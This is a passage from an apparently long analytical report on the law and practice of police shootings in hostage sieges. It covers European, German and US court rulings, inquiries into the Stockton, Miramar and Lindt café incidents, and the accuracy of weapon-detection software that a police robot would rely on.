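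The dissenter had a point, because planners who had time to think chose to send men with machine guns into a small room with tear gas in the air to rescue someone standing next to the target. McCann had called for strict review of such choices. The judges were also so closely divided that one changed vote in each case would have reversed both results. But Andronicou still establishes that the police can kill the person they came to save without breaching the Convention.

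### Gas in a Moscow theatre

On 23 October 2002, about forty armed Chechen separatists seized the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow during a performance of the musical *Nord-Ost*. They held more than 900 people for three days, with suicide bombers among the hostages, according to Global Health Rights. On 26 October, Russian special forces filled the auditorium with an opiate gas and then stormed the building, and no bomb went off. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that 130 hostages died, including ten children, while DIPublico's *Important Cases Against Russia before the European Court* attributes 125 deaths to the gas; either figure is roughly one hostage in seven.

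Sixty-four survivors and relatives took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. In Finogenov v. Russia (2011), the Court reviewed the authorities' actions more strictly where they had more time and control. The siege had taken them by surprise, and they did not control the inside of the theatre, so the Court gave them some latitude over the military side of the rescue. It was stricter about the parts they could have prepared for.

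The Court accepted the decision to storm the auditorium. The hostage-takers were demanding that Russian troops leave Chechnya, their explosives would probably have killed everyone inside if detonated, and the hostages' condition was getting worse. The applicants argued that more negotiation could have freed children, foreigners and the elderly, but the Court thought this rested on too many assumptions. The authorities could reasonably believe that mass deaths were an immediate risk, even though the hostage-takers never set off their bombs.

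The gas was harder to justify, because it affected everyone in the auditorium. The applicants called it an indiscriminate lethal weapon. The Court replied that it was dangerous and potentially lethal, but "not supposed to kill". The gas left the hostages "a high chance of survival", which depended on how well the authorities rescued them afterwards. Though it acted slowly, it knocked out most of the hostage-takers and made an explosion less likely. The Court concluded that using the gas was not disproportionate and did not breach Article 2.

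It then held unanimously that Russia had violated Article 2 in how it planned and carried out the rescue. The planners had prepared for gunshot and blast wounds, so they sent the hospitals mostly surgeons when the hostages needed toxicologists. The security service did not tell the medics about the gas until the evacuation was almost over. Most of the unconscious hostages breathed it for more than an hour before anyone carried them out. Rescuers then laid many of them on their backs, where they could choke on vomit or their own tongues, and doctors ran short of naloxone, the main antidote. One bus carried 22 people in critical condition with a single paramedic. One hospital received 213 victims in half an hour, while another, 20 metres from the theatre, took far fewer than planned. About 60 of the people who died showed no trace of medical treatment when they reached hospital.

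The Court accepted that secrecy could justify not informing the doctors beforehand, in case word reached the hostage-takers. It saw no reason to keep withholding the information once the gas was in the auditorium, when the authorities still had at least ninety minutes to find the right drugs and give new instructions.

The two halves of this judgment are in tension. If the hostages' high chance of survival depended on the rescue, and the rescue plan was flawed from the start, their chance was lower than the authorities were entitled to assume when they chose the gas. Russia had not disclosed the formula, and the Court said it could not evaluate the dose. The Court might have done better to treat the gas and the medical response as one plan and ask whether it gave the hostages a good enough chance of survival. Judging the two separately does have a practical use, because it lets a court defer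 to the state on a desperate decision and still hold it to account for ambulances, antidotes and radio contact, none of which requires guessing what a terrorist will do.

### Heavy weapons at Beslan

On 1 September 2004, the first day of the school year, more than thirty armed men seized a school in Beslan, in the Russian republic of North Ossetia. They held over a thousand people, most of them children, for more than fifty hours, and killed some of the hostages on the first two days, according to the European Court of Human Rights. On 3 September, explosions went off in the gymnasium where they were holding many of the hostages. The gunmen shot at people who tried to escape, and Russian forces attacked. More than 330 people died, over 180 of them children, and over 750 were injured, according to Irish Legal News' *Russians suffered article 2 violations over Beslan failings, rules Strasbourg*.

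In Tagayeva v. Russia (2017), a case brought by 409 people, the European Court of Human Rights again accepted the decision to use force, because the authorities had no choice after the explosions. But the forces then fired about forty charges from one type of portable flame-thrower, at least a dozen rockets from another, at least 28 grenade-launcher charges, eight high-fragmentation tank shells, and 7,000 rounds from automatic weapons and machine guns. The Court found that such massive use of indiscriminate weapons could not be "absolutely necessary" in an operation whose main purpose was to save lives.

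In *Case of Tagayeva and Others v. Russia*, the government said that its troops had used the heaviest weapons only after six in the evening, when every living hostage was out of the building. Other evidence, including a report by the North Ossetian parliament, indicated that tanks had fired between two and half past four. The Court thought that Russia's explanation was inadequate whichever time was right, because nobody had explained how the men firing could tell that no hostages remained inside. Russia had also failed to investigate properly, so the Court could not determine who had died from which weapon, but it inferred that state fire had contributed "to some extent" to the casualties. Judges Hajiyev and Dedov disputed the majority's conclusion that the troops had used these weapons while hostages and gunmen were still mixed together, and that it had been impossible to limit the danger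 to the hostages.

The law and the chain of command had made the disaster more likely. Russia's terrorism statute did not limit the choice of weapons, and it gave those taking part in an operation near-blanket immunity for harm they caused. Without clear rules, officials referred to the Army Field Manual, which is for combat. The operational headquarters had not planned an assault and left the choice of weapons to the commander of the security service's special forces, whom the criminal investigators do not seem to have questioned. In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had committed a separate breach of Article 2 by failing to keep clear lines of command, share important details, and plan for equipment and logistics.

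The sieges at Beslan and the Moscow theatre had much in common, and in both the captors had surrounded their hostages with bombs. The Court reached different conclusions about the weapons used by the state because the gas in Moscow left hostages with a good chance of being revived, while a tank shell fired into the school canteen at Beslan left a child inside with very little chance of survival. The Court did not forbid heavy weapons outright, but it wrote that if they were truly unavoidable, commanders had to supervise and control them strictly at every stage to minimise the danger to the hostages.

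### Shooting down a hijacked aircraft

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft and circled over Frankfurt's banking district, threatening to crash into the European Central Bank. The police evacuated the high-rises while two fighter jets tracked the plane. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed without resisting. This incident and the September 11 attacks led the German parliament to pass the Aviation Security Act of January 2005. Section 14(3) allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft that someone was about to use to kill people, if there was no other way to stop it. Six people who often flew challenged the provision.

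The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck down the German law that allowed the military to shoot down hijacked passenger planes. The Court found that Parliament had no power to let the military use military weapons in a domestic emergency, but its main argument concerned the passengers and crew. They could do nothing to save themselves, and the state would be killing them as a means of saving others. This would treat them as "mere objects", which the German constitution's guarantee of human dignity forbids.

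The Court's ruling did not depend on whether the passengers' deaths were a means of bringing down the aircraft. In virtually all cases the shot would kill everyone on board, and for the judges, knowingly killing innocent people under these conditions was enough to rule it out. Lepsius, writing in the *German Law Journal*, likewise summarised the ruling as a bar on causing the "deliberate death of innocent people". A double-effect philosopher could still fairly criticise the Court's wording, because the deaths are not the means if the plan would work even with every passenger parachuting to safety.

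The strongest argument for the law was that the passengers were going to die anyway, perhaps within minutes, and that shooting down the plane would at least save the people on the ground. The Court rejected this argument, holding that the constitution protects a life equally however little of it remains. It also doubted that anyone could know the passengers were doomed. Pilots' and cabin crews' associations had told it that communication from a hijacked aircraft is unreliable, that fighter pilots can see little of what is happening on board, and that the situation can change within seconds. The Frankfurt hijacking had ended without any deaths. The argument from uncertainty is easier to accept, but unlike the argument from equal protection, it would lose force if better sensors could settle the facts.

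The Court also rejected the arguments that passengers consent to the risk by boarding, which it called an "entirely preposterous fiction", and that they become part of the weapon. The state must protect the people in the target building, but only by constitutional means. This is a hard conclusion because it could require a government to let a full airliner hit a full stadium. The Court did not decide whether a minister who ordered the plane shot down anyway, or a pilot who obeyed, would be guilty of a crime. It also left open whether citizens might have to sacrifice their lives to defeat an attack aimed at destroying the state itself.

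The Court saw no conflict with dignity in shooting down a plane carrying only hijackers. They can avert the shot by turning away or landing, and holding them responsible for their actions respects them as people who make choices. The Court recognised that the state also owes protection to people on the ground, whom falling wreckage could kill. It left that danger to the judgment of whoever gave the order, noting evidence that the air force should not fire if debris was certain to harm people in a densely populated area. The Court therefore allowed the risk to bystanders to be weighed, but ruled out the near-certain killing of passengers altogether.

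In the bank case, the ruling would forbid a law allowing the police to shoot through the cashier, even to save the other seventeen hostages. It would not forbid a law allowing a shot that might miss and hit her, provided that the police needed to take it and had done what they could to reduce that risk.

### The UN rapporteur's stricter rule

In a 2010 study of targeted killings for the UN Human Rights Council, Philip Alston appeared to rule out even that shot. He wrote that, outside armed conflict, a drone killing of "anyone other than the target", such as family members or others in the vicinity, would be an arbitrary deprivation of life for which the state and individuals could be liable.

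If the sentence were a rule for all police force, it would condemn intended and foreseen deaths, as the German court did, but also every risk that turned out badly. Suppose two marksmen each take a one-in-fifty risk of hitting a hostage to stop a robber from executing her. One hits the robber and the other hits the hostage. On this reading, only the second has taken part in an arbitrary killing, though both made the same choice on the same information. This reading is inconsistent with Finogenov, in which the Court accepted the use of a gas that killed well over a hundred innocent people, and with Andronicou.

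Alston's sentence fits the text better if it is read more narrowly, as being about deaths that the state foresees when it fires at a target. He was discussing missiles fired at a chosen person, often at a house or car, where the people firing have good reason to expect that others nearby will die. He was also arguing against loose exceptions. He compared the case for such strikes outside a war to the "ticking-time bomb" argument for torture, in which a rare imagined emergency becomes a standing excuse. He did not think drones were subject to special rules, since he wrote elsewhere in the study that the criteria for who may be killed should not depend on the choice of weapon. On this reading, his sentence about foreseen deaths is compatible with Finogenov. The European Court itself distinguished the German ruling in these terms, observing that the hostages in the theatre were not in "the same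 desperate situation" as passengers on a hijacked aircraft.

In the Moscow case, the European Court held Russia responsible for failing to rescue people whom the gas had left alive. But it refused to say that releasing the gas violated the hostages' right to life merely because some of them died of it.

The two situations also differ in who stood to benefit, although the Court did not put it this way. If the authorities were right about the bombs, the gas improved each hostage's own chance of leaving the theatre alive. Shooting down the aircraft would have removed any chance the passengers had of surviving, in order to save other people. The chance of survival that a rescue offers a hostage can partly justify the danger it puts her in. A pedestrian outside the bank does not benefit from the rescue, so it is harder to justify exposing him to the same risk from gunfire, especially when officers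 could have cleared the pavement. None of these rulings sets a separate numerical limit for bystanders, but the duty to take feasible precautions applies to people on the pavement as well as those inside the bank.

### Why an American hostage may have no claim

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable seizures, and American courts treat a police shooting of a suspect as a seizure. In Tennessee v. Garner (1985), an officer had shot a fifteen-year-old in the back of the head as he climbed a fence after a burglary. The Supreme Court held that police may not kill a fleeing suspect unless they have probable cause to believe he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to someone. Graham v. Connor (1989) set the general standard that force must be objectively reasonable from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene. This standard is easier to satisfy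 than the European test of absolute necessity.

The U.S. Supreme Court moved American law somewhat closer to McCann in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). In April 2016 an officer near Houston stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive off, the officer jumped onto the doorsill and, two seconds later, fired two shots into the car, though he could not see inside. Barnes died. The lower courts had considered only those two seconds, when the officer was clinging to a moving car and could reasonably fear for his life. The Supreme Court held unanimously that judges must consider the totality of the circumstances, including relevant earlier events. But it did not decide whether an officer's own part in creating the danger counts against him. The finding against Britain in McCann was based on the authorities' part in creating the need to shoot.

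Barnes could sue because he was the person the officer was trying to stop. A hostage's claim often fails before a court considers whether the shooting was reasonable. In *Hawatmeh v. City of Henderson* (2025), the Ninth Circuit took the facts from the family's complaint. On 3 November 2020, a neighbour broke into the Hawatmehs' apartment in Henderson, Nevada, and killed the mother and a housekeeper. He badly wounded the daughter, then dragged twelve-year-old Joseph into the family's car. In a call of about 17 minutes with the emergency dispatcher, he demanded a helicopter and repeatedly threatened to kill the boy. At least 17 officers surrounded the car, which never moved, while a SWAT team was on its way.

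At 11:24:31 a sergeant told one officer to take the shot if he had it. Five seconds later the officer fired once and killed the gunman. Two seconds after that, other officers opened fire on the car while the sergeant shouted at them to stop, and their bullets killed Joseph.

The court held that the police had never seized Joseph. Under the Supreme Court's cases, a seizure by force requires an intent to restrain, so accidental force and force used for another purpose do not qualify. The officers had been trying to rescue Joseph, not arrest him. He had raised his hands when they ordered him to, but he could not submit to the police while another man was pointing a gun at him. The family argued that he had stopped being a hostage when the gunman died. The court answered that two seconds were not enough for the police to take control of the situation, although a longer interval might be.

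Under the same circuit's earlier decision in Villanueva v. California, officers who shoot at a car to stop it seize an innocent passenger whom they hit, even if they did not know the passenger was there. Oddly, the passenger has no such constitutional claim if a gunman is holding them hostage. The law on bystanders is similarly uncertain. In 2024 a federal trial court in Los Angeles found that police had seized a man standing several feet from the suspect they were aiming at, but it gave the officer immunity. *Officer Intent and Excessive Force* (Preis 2025) calls the law on people harmed by police mistakes "surprisingly uncertain". It is clear, Preis wrote, that the officer must intend a seizure, but much less clear whether the officer must also intend the kind and degree of force that the victim suffered.

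Joseph's father also relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which protects a parent's relationship with a child from official conduct that "shocks the conscience". When officers must make a snap decision, their conduct meets that standard only if they acted with a purpose to harm unrelated to legitimate police work, and nobody alleged such a purpose. Although the standoff had lasted many minutes, the court treated the decision to fire as a snap one because the danger kept changing and the officers fired less than a minute after hearing that the man had told Joseph to open his mouth.

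Even if the court had found a violation, the family would probably not have won damages. American police have qualified immunity from damages unless they broke a right that earlier cases had clearly established, and the court knew of no earlier case about a hostage like Joseph. Simple Justice's *The Point Isn't To Kill The Hostage* (2025), a critical commentary, pointed out that no similar case is needed when a violation is obvious enough, and that the court did not consider whether killing a hostage was that obvious. One argument for giving officers some protection is that liability would leave them unable to defend themselves. A court accepted this argument in a case described by Wallentine, a former police chief, in *Qualified Immunity for Gunshots That Hit Innocent Passenger*. Officers had fired 34 shots at a man who kept shooting at them, and hit his innocent passenger. But nobody was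 shooting at the officers in Henderson when they killed Joseph.

The trial court had dismissed the Hawatmehs' claims under Nevada law but left the family free to bring them again. In Strasbourg, the family would not have had to prove that the police seized Joseph or meant him harm. The state would have had to explain who was authorised to fire, what the other officers knew about the planned shot, and why so many officers were pointing guns at a car with a child in it. The state might have had good answers, and Andronicou suggests that it could have won.

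### What these duties require of any decision-maker

An officer or machine that decides to fire must know where the innocent people are at that moment, and must stop when the reason for firing is gone. At Beslan, nobody could explain how the troops knew that the canteen was empty. In Henderson, the reason to shoot disappeared two seconds before the shots that killed Joseph. A police robot would make the same errors if it located the hostages when it entered the bank and did not check again, or if it finished a burst after the robber had fallen.

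The European test for honest mistakes is harder to apply to a machine. In McCann, the court excused the soldiers because they held their beliefs honestly and for good reasons. Software does not hold beliefs in that sense, so a court would probably look at the people who chose and deployed the machine. It would ask whether they had tested it among frightened crowds and in poor light, and whether they knew how often it mistook a phone for a gun. If its designers had programmed it to treat a 70 per cent chance that a man was a robber as a certainty, they would have repeated the mistake of the Gibraltar planners, who treated a guess as fact.

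Programming the machine also requires someone to decide in advance what it should do when the only available shot would kill a hostage. Under a rule to fire whenever the shot is expected to save more people than it kills, the machine would be authorised to shoot through the cashier. The German court did not decide how the criminal law should treat a person who made such a choice in an emergency, but it held that parliament may not authorise the choice beforehand. If parliament may not do so, it is hard to see how a police force could do so through software.

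Whoever fires the shot cannot carry out all of the state's duties. Commanders have to clear the street, choose a weapon that leaves the hostages a real chance of surviving, tell the doctors what they are about to treat, and have ambulances ready. Afterwards the state must hold an investigation that can establish what happened and identify and punish those responsible. A machine's log might record the time of each shot more reliably than the witnesses at Beslan could, but investigators would still need to find out who had authorised the machine to fire and what that person knew about the people inside.

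## How police decide to shoot in a robbery or siege

Before an officer shoots a robber, she and her commanders have usually made half a dozen other judgments, some hours earlier. Each depends on information that goes out of date, sometimes within a second. Official inquiries have traced hostage deaths to different judgments in this sequence, and have found that some officers judged correctly while colleagues a few feet away did not.

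### From the cordon to the last shot

Police who arrive at a robbery first try to contain it. They cover the exits, close the street and move bystanders away, so they need to know the layout of the building, who is nearby and how many officers they have. The layout stays the same, but a crowd can gather on the pavement within minutes, and a cordon around a bank is no use once the robbers have reached a car.

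Police also have to tell the robbers from the hostages. At the bank with two robbers and eighteen hostages, officers might combine witnesses' descriptions, security camera pictures and phone calls from people inside. A marksman needs to know both what a robber looks like and where he is standing. A good description may stay accurate all day, but officers have to locate the robber again each time he moves.

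If the cordon holds, negotiators try to talk the robbers out. According to *Inquest into the deaths arising from the Lindt Café siege* (State Coroner of New South Wales, 2017), "contain and negotiate" became the main approach there after critics blamed police for rushing into danger and provoking deadly confrontations. Commanders do not force entry as long as the talks are making progress and the hostage-taker has not killed or seriously injured anyone and is not about to. It usually takes hours to judge whether talks are making progress, and someone has to keep track of what the hostage-taker has asked for and what he has given in return, because commanders can otherwise easily mistake silence for calm.

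The threat can change quickly. Officers watch where the gun is pointing and whether the gunman separates one hostage from the rest, and they listen for shots. These signs may last only seconds and are often ambiguous, since a shot could be an execution, a warning or an accident.

Commanders must then decide whether to wait or go in. The New South Wales police prepare two kinds of entry. An Emergency Action is a rapid response to a killing or an imminent threat of one. In a Deliberate Action, officers enter at a time they choose, ideally when the hostage-taker is least alert. Both are dangerous, and a commander has to compare the risk of entering with the risk of staying outside, though she can't measure either. Her estimate may depend on a fact she can't check, such as whether a bag contains a real bomb.

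An officer deciding whether to shoot has to consider who is beside and behind the target. A bullet may pass through the target, bounce off a wall or break up on a table leg, so it can hit people the officer cannot see. Once anyone moves, the officer's information about where people are is out of date.

An officer who opens fire must also decide when to stop. In ballistics tests for the Sydney inquest, 17 aimed shots from a police rifle took 3.69 seconds on average, and five took less than one second. Trainers used to tell officers to fire a set number of rounds, perhaps two, and then check the result. Inspector Nigel Kefford, a British firearms expert, told the inquest that trainers had dropped this instruction because it could keep officers from disabling someone quickly enough. They now teach officers to fire until they are convinced the threat is over. A man who drops to the floor may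 be dying, taking cover or reaching for a detonator, so an officer following this rule will sometimes fire several more rounds than necessary.

### Stockton: 600 rounds at one car

On 16 July 2014, three armed men robbed a Bank of the West branch in Stockton, California. The city's police chief asked the Police Foundation, an American research group, to review his officers' response. The review, *A Heist Gone Bad* (Braziel, Bell and Watson, 2015), drew on video, radio recordings and interviews with more than 50 people.

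The first officer reached the bank 83 seconds after the call entered the dispatch system, and a second arrived 65 seconds later. Within another 16 seconds the robbers came out with the branch manager, Kelly Huber, saw the police and went back inside. Officers expected the incident to slow down and negotiations to begin. Two minutes later the robbers came out again, each holding a woman at gunpoint. Besides Huber, they had taken a teller, Stephanie Koussaya, and a customer, Misty Holt-Singh, whose twelve-year-old daughter was waiting in the car outside.

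One officer got within a few feet of them with a semi-automatic rifle. He considered firing but realised that at that distance the bullet would go through a robber and into a hostage. He then decided against shooting out the tyres of Huber's car, which the robbers were taking, because too many civilians were nearby. Both decisions seem right, but the robbers drove away with the three women. Containment failed partly because the police had arrived so quickly that they had no time to form a plan. Most of the officers also did not know that bank employees were watching the robbery live on camera and describing it to police dispatchers.

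Over the next hour the robbers drove about 60 miles. One of them fired more than 100 rounds at the police from an AK-47 and disabled 14 of their vehicles. The robbers pushed Huber out after one of them accidentally shot her in the leg, and Koussaya jumped out at about 50 miles an hour. Police policy was not to shoot at a moving car, and for most of the chase officers kept to it. Captain Doug Anderson made an exception when he saw the gunman waiting at a motorway exit to ambush the officers behind him. Anderson fired a couple of shots and the car drove off. His colleagues were sure he had saved lives.

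Shortly before 3.18 p.m. officers shot out the tyres, and the car stopped on a wide road with Holt-Singh still inside. A watch commander had tried to limit the number of police cars in the chase, but dozens had kept going. Nobody had planned for what to do when the car stopped or designated particular officers to shoot. Thirty-two officers fired at the end of the chase, and the police fired more than 600 rounds at the car in all. One officer lay on the ground looking for someone to aim at while a colleague standing over him fired repeatedly. When he shouted to ask what the target was, the colleague answered that it was the car.

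Ten police bullets hit Holt-Singh and killed her. Officers also killed two of the robbers. The third, who had probably used her as a shield, was unhurt.

The reviewers concluded that some officers had fired only because others were firing, which police call sympathetic fire, and that officers had fired many of the rounds after the threat had ended. Although the review's stated aim was to draw lessons and not to blame anyone, the reviewers described 600 rounds as excessive and unnecessary. They could not say how many would have been reasonable.

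The same review describes officers who behaved very differently. One fired four shots, saw the gunman in the back go down, and stopped. Others moved to get a clearer view, or never fired because they had no clear shot or saw no threat. The reviewers did not count how many officers fell into each group, so an error rate cannot be calculated. But officers who had been through the same frightening hour reached opposite decisions about the same car, so the mistake was avoidable. The officers who made it failed to identify a target and to recognize when to stop firing. Commanders had made both failures more likely by not planning how to stop the car. The European Court of Human Rights requires this kind of planning.

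### Miramar: a shootout in rush-hour traffic

On 5 December 2019 two men hijacked a UPS truck during a jewellery robbery in Coral Gables, Florida, and took the driver, Frank Ordonez, with them. The police chased the truck until it got stuck in traffic on Miramar Parkway, according to CBS News' *Cases against former Miami-Dade officers involved in fatal 2019 UPS shootout dismissed*. The robbers and 20 officers exchanged fire. Both robbers died, as did Ordonez, 27, and Rick Cutshaw, 70, who was driving home from work.

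According to Torres (2026), in *Broward prosecutors move forward with appeal of Miami-Dade deputy’s ‘Stand Your Ground’*, investigators found that one bullet fired by Officer Rodolfo Mirabal struck Cutshaw. They found that five bullets, from Mirabal and his colleagues Jose Mateo, Richard Santiesteban and Leslie Lee, struck Ordonez.

The officers' check on who was beside and behind the target failed. Traffic had stopped the truck in a very dangerous place for a gunfight, with a hostage inside and commuters in cars around it. At a hearing in August 2025, prosecutors argued that the officers had other options, while the defence said that the officers had to return fire to defend themselves, according to Local 10 News' *Witness describes deadly 2019 Miramar shootout in suspended officer’s ‘stand your ground’* (2025).

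A grand jury indicted the four officers in June 2024, charging Mirabal with two counts of manslaughter and the others with one each. In September 2025 Judge Ernest Kollra dismissed the case against Mateo. *Judge accepts 'Stand Your Ground' defense in UPS driver fatal shooting case* (Ceballos, 2025) reports that he relied on Florida's "Stand Your Ground" law, which allows people to use deadly force if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent imminent death or great bodily harm. In March 2026 he ruled the same way for the other three. The Broward State Attorney's Office (2026) objected that this immunity should not cover the deaths of bystanders who posed no danger to the officers, and that a defence put to a jury differs from immunity from prosecution.

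Prosecutors initially planned to appeal all four rulings. In April 2026 they announced that the state would drop the appeals concerning Mateo, Santiesteban and Lee, and by 27 May only Mirabal's case was still on appeal, according to Torres. Mirabal is the only one of the four charged over Cutshaw's death.

The prosecutors' objection has some force. The robbers were shooting, so an officer could reasonably believe that he had to shoot back. But he could still have taken too little care to protect the hostage in the truck and the man in the next car. Because the judge granted immunity before trial, no jury had considered whether any of the four officers took enough care.

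### The Lindt café: ten minutes too long

On the morning of 15 December 2014, Man Haron Monis took 18 people hostage in the Lindt café in Martin Place, Sydney. He had a sawn-off shotgun and a backpack that he said contained a bomb, and he claimed to be acting for Islamic State. The police surrounded the café, posted snipers and tried to negotiate. The siege lasted more than sixteen hours.

The State Coroner of New South Wales found that the negotiations never made progress. The negotiators did not realise this, because they had no system for assessing progress. They missed eight calls from hostages, four of them probably because the whole team was in a handover briefing. Monis demanded that the lights in Martin Place be turned off. The police could easily have arranged this, but nobody pursued it until after midnight. The negotiators and a consultant psychiatrist told commanders that the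 talks were progressing, that the café was calm and, late in the night, that Monis was beginning to "settle".

Tactical officers had drawn up a plan for an assault, called a Deliberate Action, but successive commanders refused to approve it. The coroner thought they should have approved it, since that would not have committed them to using it. He accepted that it was reasonable not to launch the assault, given the advice commanders were getting and the possibility that a bomb would kill everyone inside. Simon Chesterman, a senior British police officer who gave expert evidence, first called this a very difficult decision, but later said that the police should have gone in as the situation deteriorated.

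The remaining option was the Emergency Action, which was to be triggered by the death or serious injury of a hostage, or an imminent threat of either. The coroner considered this trigger appropriate, but in practice an imminent threat was not enough. The commander on duty that night admitted that he was so worried about the bomb that he could not have ordered the entry until Monis had killed someone, though he later tried to withdraw the admission. He had no policy on how to weigh the danger of a bomb against the danger of waiting.

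At 2.03 a.m. six hostages ran out, and Monis fired in their direction, hitting the glass above the door. The coroner held that commanders were entitled to assess the situation briefly but should then have sent officers in. They were still assessing it ten minutes later. They could not rewind the video of the escape, and the sound from a listening device reached them at least three minutes late. Snipers saw Monis make a hostage, Tori Johnson, kneel, but their report apparently never reached the command post. At about 2.11 Monis fired again. A negotiator outside texted a colleague in the command post about the shot, but none of the commanders recalled hearing of it. At 2.13 Monis shot Johnson dead, and officers began to enter about 50 seconds later.

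Two officers fired 22 rounds at Monis within a few seconds and killed him. Bullet fragments hit four hostages and killed one, Katrina Dawson, who was taking cover on the floor where the officers could not see her. The coroner found that the officers had fired lawfully and had not fired too many rounds, because they had to be sure that Monis could no longer shoot anyone or set off a bomb. A second team was driven back when one of its own stun devices bounced off a door, and it entered about twelve seconds after the first. The coroner could not say whether the outcome would have been different if both teams had entered at the same time.

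The police in Sydney therefore misjudged the rising threat and when to enter, and messages that did not get through made this worse. This verdict relies partly on hindsight, but the officer who had commanded the operation until ten that evening also said he would have expected an entry after the first shot. Chesterman agreed that the police should have gone in then, though he could not swear that he would have given the order himself.

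Johnson's family argued that the police should have set automatic triggers for an assault in advance, such as a shot or an escape, so that no commander could hesitate. The coroner rejected this because a shot, an escape or a kneeling hostage could each mean several things, and an automatic assault might have put the hostages in more danger. He wanted commanders to think through such events beforehand but judge them as they happened. The same objection would apply to a software rule, which would also have to give a shot a single meaning.

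The coroner called the snipers' restraint "entirely reasonable". For about ten minutes that evening, some of them could see part of the back and side of a man's head through a window, but they held their fire. They were not certain that the man was Monis, and a flag hid whoever might be next to him.

The snipers and their commanders believed they could not lawfully shoot Monis because he posed no imminent danger to anyone. The coroner thought this view of the law too restrictive, given the gun, the suspected bomb, the threats and Monis's refusal to negotiate. Chesterman suggested that an immediate threat to life was arguably present throughout the siege. That reading is much looser than Heyns's test, which requires a threat within seconds.

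The coroner's view is strongest when the hostage-taker has a bomb, because a man with his thumb on a switch may give no warning before he presses it. But if every armed hostage-taker is an immediate threat for as long as the siege lasts, the police may shoot him whenever they get a clear view, and the requirement of imminence barely restricts them. The coroner applied a narrower standard to storming the café. He looked for a particular event that made violence more likely, and found one at 2.03.

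### How well officers shoot and judge

Chesterman told the inquest that in real operations even highly trained British officers miss about half the time. He spoke as an expert, from experience, and gave no sample or dates. In 2008, Bernard Rostker and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published an evaluation of firearms training in the New York police, which drew on a larger record. Between 1998 and 2006, officers' average hit rate was 18 per cent in gunfights and 30 per cent when the suspect did not shoot back. These figures mostly describe patrol officers with pistols, often at close range and taken by surprise, so they are a poor guide to how accurately a police marksman can shoot with a rifle, a steady rest and time to aim.

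A well-aimed bullet can break up on an obstacle and still kill someone nearby. The pathologist in Sydney found 16 gunshot wounds on Monis and thought that seven of the 22 rounds fired had probably hit him intact, and that two more might have. Monis had stacked tables and chairs around himself, and one chair alone had ten bullet holes in it. A forensic scientist agreed that the shots were consistently on target, but bullet fragments still killed Dawson, who was on the floor.

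Officers also shoot people who turn out to be unarmed. In a 2020 study in *Police Quarterly*, the American criminologist Paul Taylor put 306 serving officers through a scenario in a firearms simulator. They answered a routine call and met a man who suddenly drew an object from his pocket. When the object was a phone, 28 per cent of officers given no further description shot him. The figure was 62 per cent among officers whose dispatcher had said he seemed to be holding a gun, and 6 per cent among those told he was holding a phone.

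Taylor designed the scene to be ambiguous, and nobody could get hurt, so these figures should not be read as error rates for real streets. The differences between the groups are more informative. One wrong sentence over the radio more than doubled mistaken shootings, and a correct one nearly eliminated them. The soldiers in Gibraltar had acted on a similarly mistaken briefing.

People's memories of shootings are also unreliable. One of the two officers who shot at Monis told investigators three days later that he could not say whether he had fired, though he had fired five times. He said the memory came back a week or two afterwards. Geoffrey Alpert, a criminologist who advised the inquest, reported that most officers involved in shootings cannot accurately recall how many rounds they fired. An officer may therefore honestly give investigators a wrong account of what she saw and why she fired.

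This record is biased towards failure, because long public inquiries rarely examine cases in which an officer talks a robber into surrendering, but some successes are reported. On 13 April 2024 a man with a knife killed six people and injured ten others at a shopping centre in Bondi Junction, Sydney. Inspector Amy Scott entered the centre minutes after the attack began and shot him dead, according to Inside State Government's *NSW Govt considers Bondi Junction stabbing inquest recommendations*. He had already stabbed many people, so she had much less doubt about the threat than the commanders at the Lindt café did. People can also die while police wait for complete information.

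### How hostages die

*Numbered Lives*, a 1977 RAND study of 77 international hostage episodes by Brian Jenkins and colleagues, found that more hostages died during assaults by security forces than were executed by their captors. The finding supports patience, but the episodes were political hostage-takings from half a century ago. Bank robbers usually want to get away alive, so negotiators have more to offer them.

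The comparison is also skewed because commanders tend to storm a building when they think the hostages are about to die, so assaults are concentrated in the most dangerous sieges. Some of the hostages who died in those assaults would have died anyway. A fair test would compare sieges that were equally dangerous when commanders decided whether to storm the building, but that level of danger is hard to establish afterwards.

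Assaults also vary widely. One hostage in 72 died in the Lima rescue, and roughly one in seven died in the Moscow theatre rescue. A commander could learn little about her own plan from a figure that combined the two.

The Lindt café siege is hard to classify even on its own, because Monis executed one hostage, Johnson, while the police were waiting, and police fire killed another, Dawson, during the assault. If officers had gone in soon after 2.03, Johnson might have lived, but nobody can say whether Dawson would have.

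## Which of these judgments a machine could make

Software can already handle some of the tasks that officers got wrong in Stockton and Sydney. It can find a gun in a video frame in less than a tenth of a second, and it does not open fire just because the officer next to it has. But a police robot would have to make every judgment in the sequence, and one that was poor at recognising a surrender would still kill people unlawfully, however good it was at finding guns.

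The evidence comes from tests of separate parts of the task, mostly on photographs and recorded video. Vision-language models take in pictures and answer questions about them in words. Research on these models is growing fast, but their use in high-stakes surveillance "remains limited and underexplored", according to *VESSI* (2026), a study of one such system.

### Finding a gun

A weapon detector is a neural network trained on thousands of pictures with the weapons marked. In each camera frame, it draws boxes around anything that resembles those weapons and gives each box a confidence score. The operator sets a threshold, and every box that scores above it counts as a weapon. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more of the guns but also mistakes more phones for guns.

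Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, tested a detector of this kind on 2,191 images that were not in its training data. About 94 per cent of the objects it flagged were weapons, and it missed about one in ten of the weapons in the images, which is a good result for ordinary hardware. Look-alikes, typically phones and wallets, make detection harder. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) identifies further difficulties in poor picture quality, changing light and the small size of most guns on screen.

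A detector also depends on the pictures its makers chose to train it on. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) found that public datasets showed mainly guns and knives and contained few Indian scenes, so its researchers filmed blunt weapons themselves. A detector trained without such pictures might miss a robber with an iron bar.

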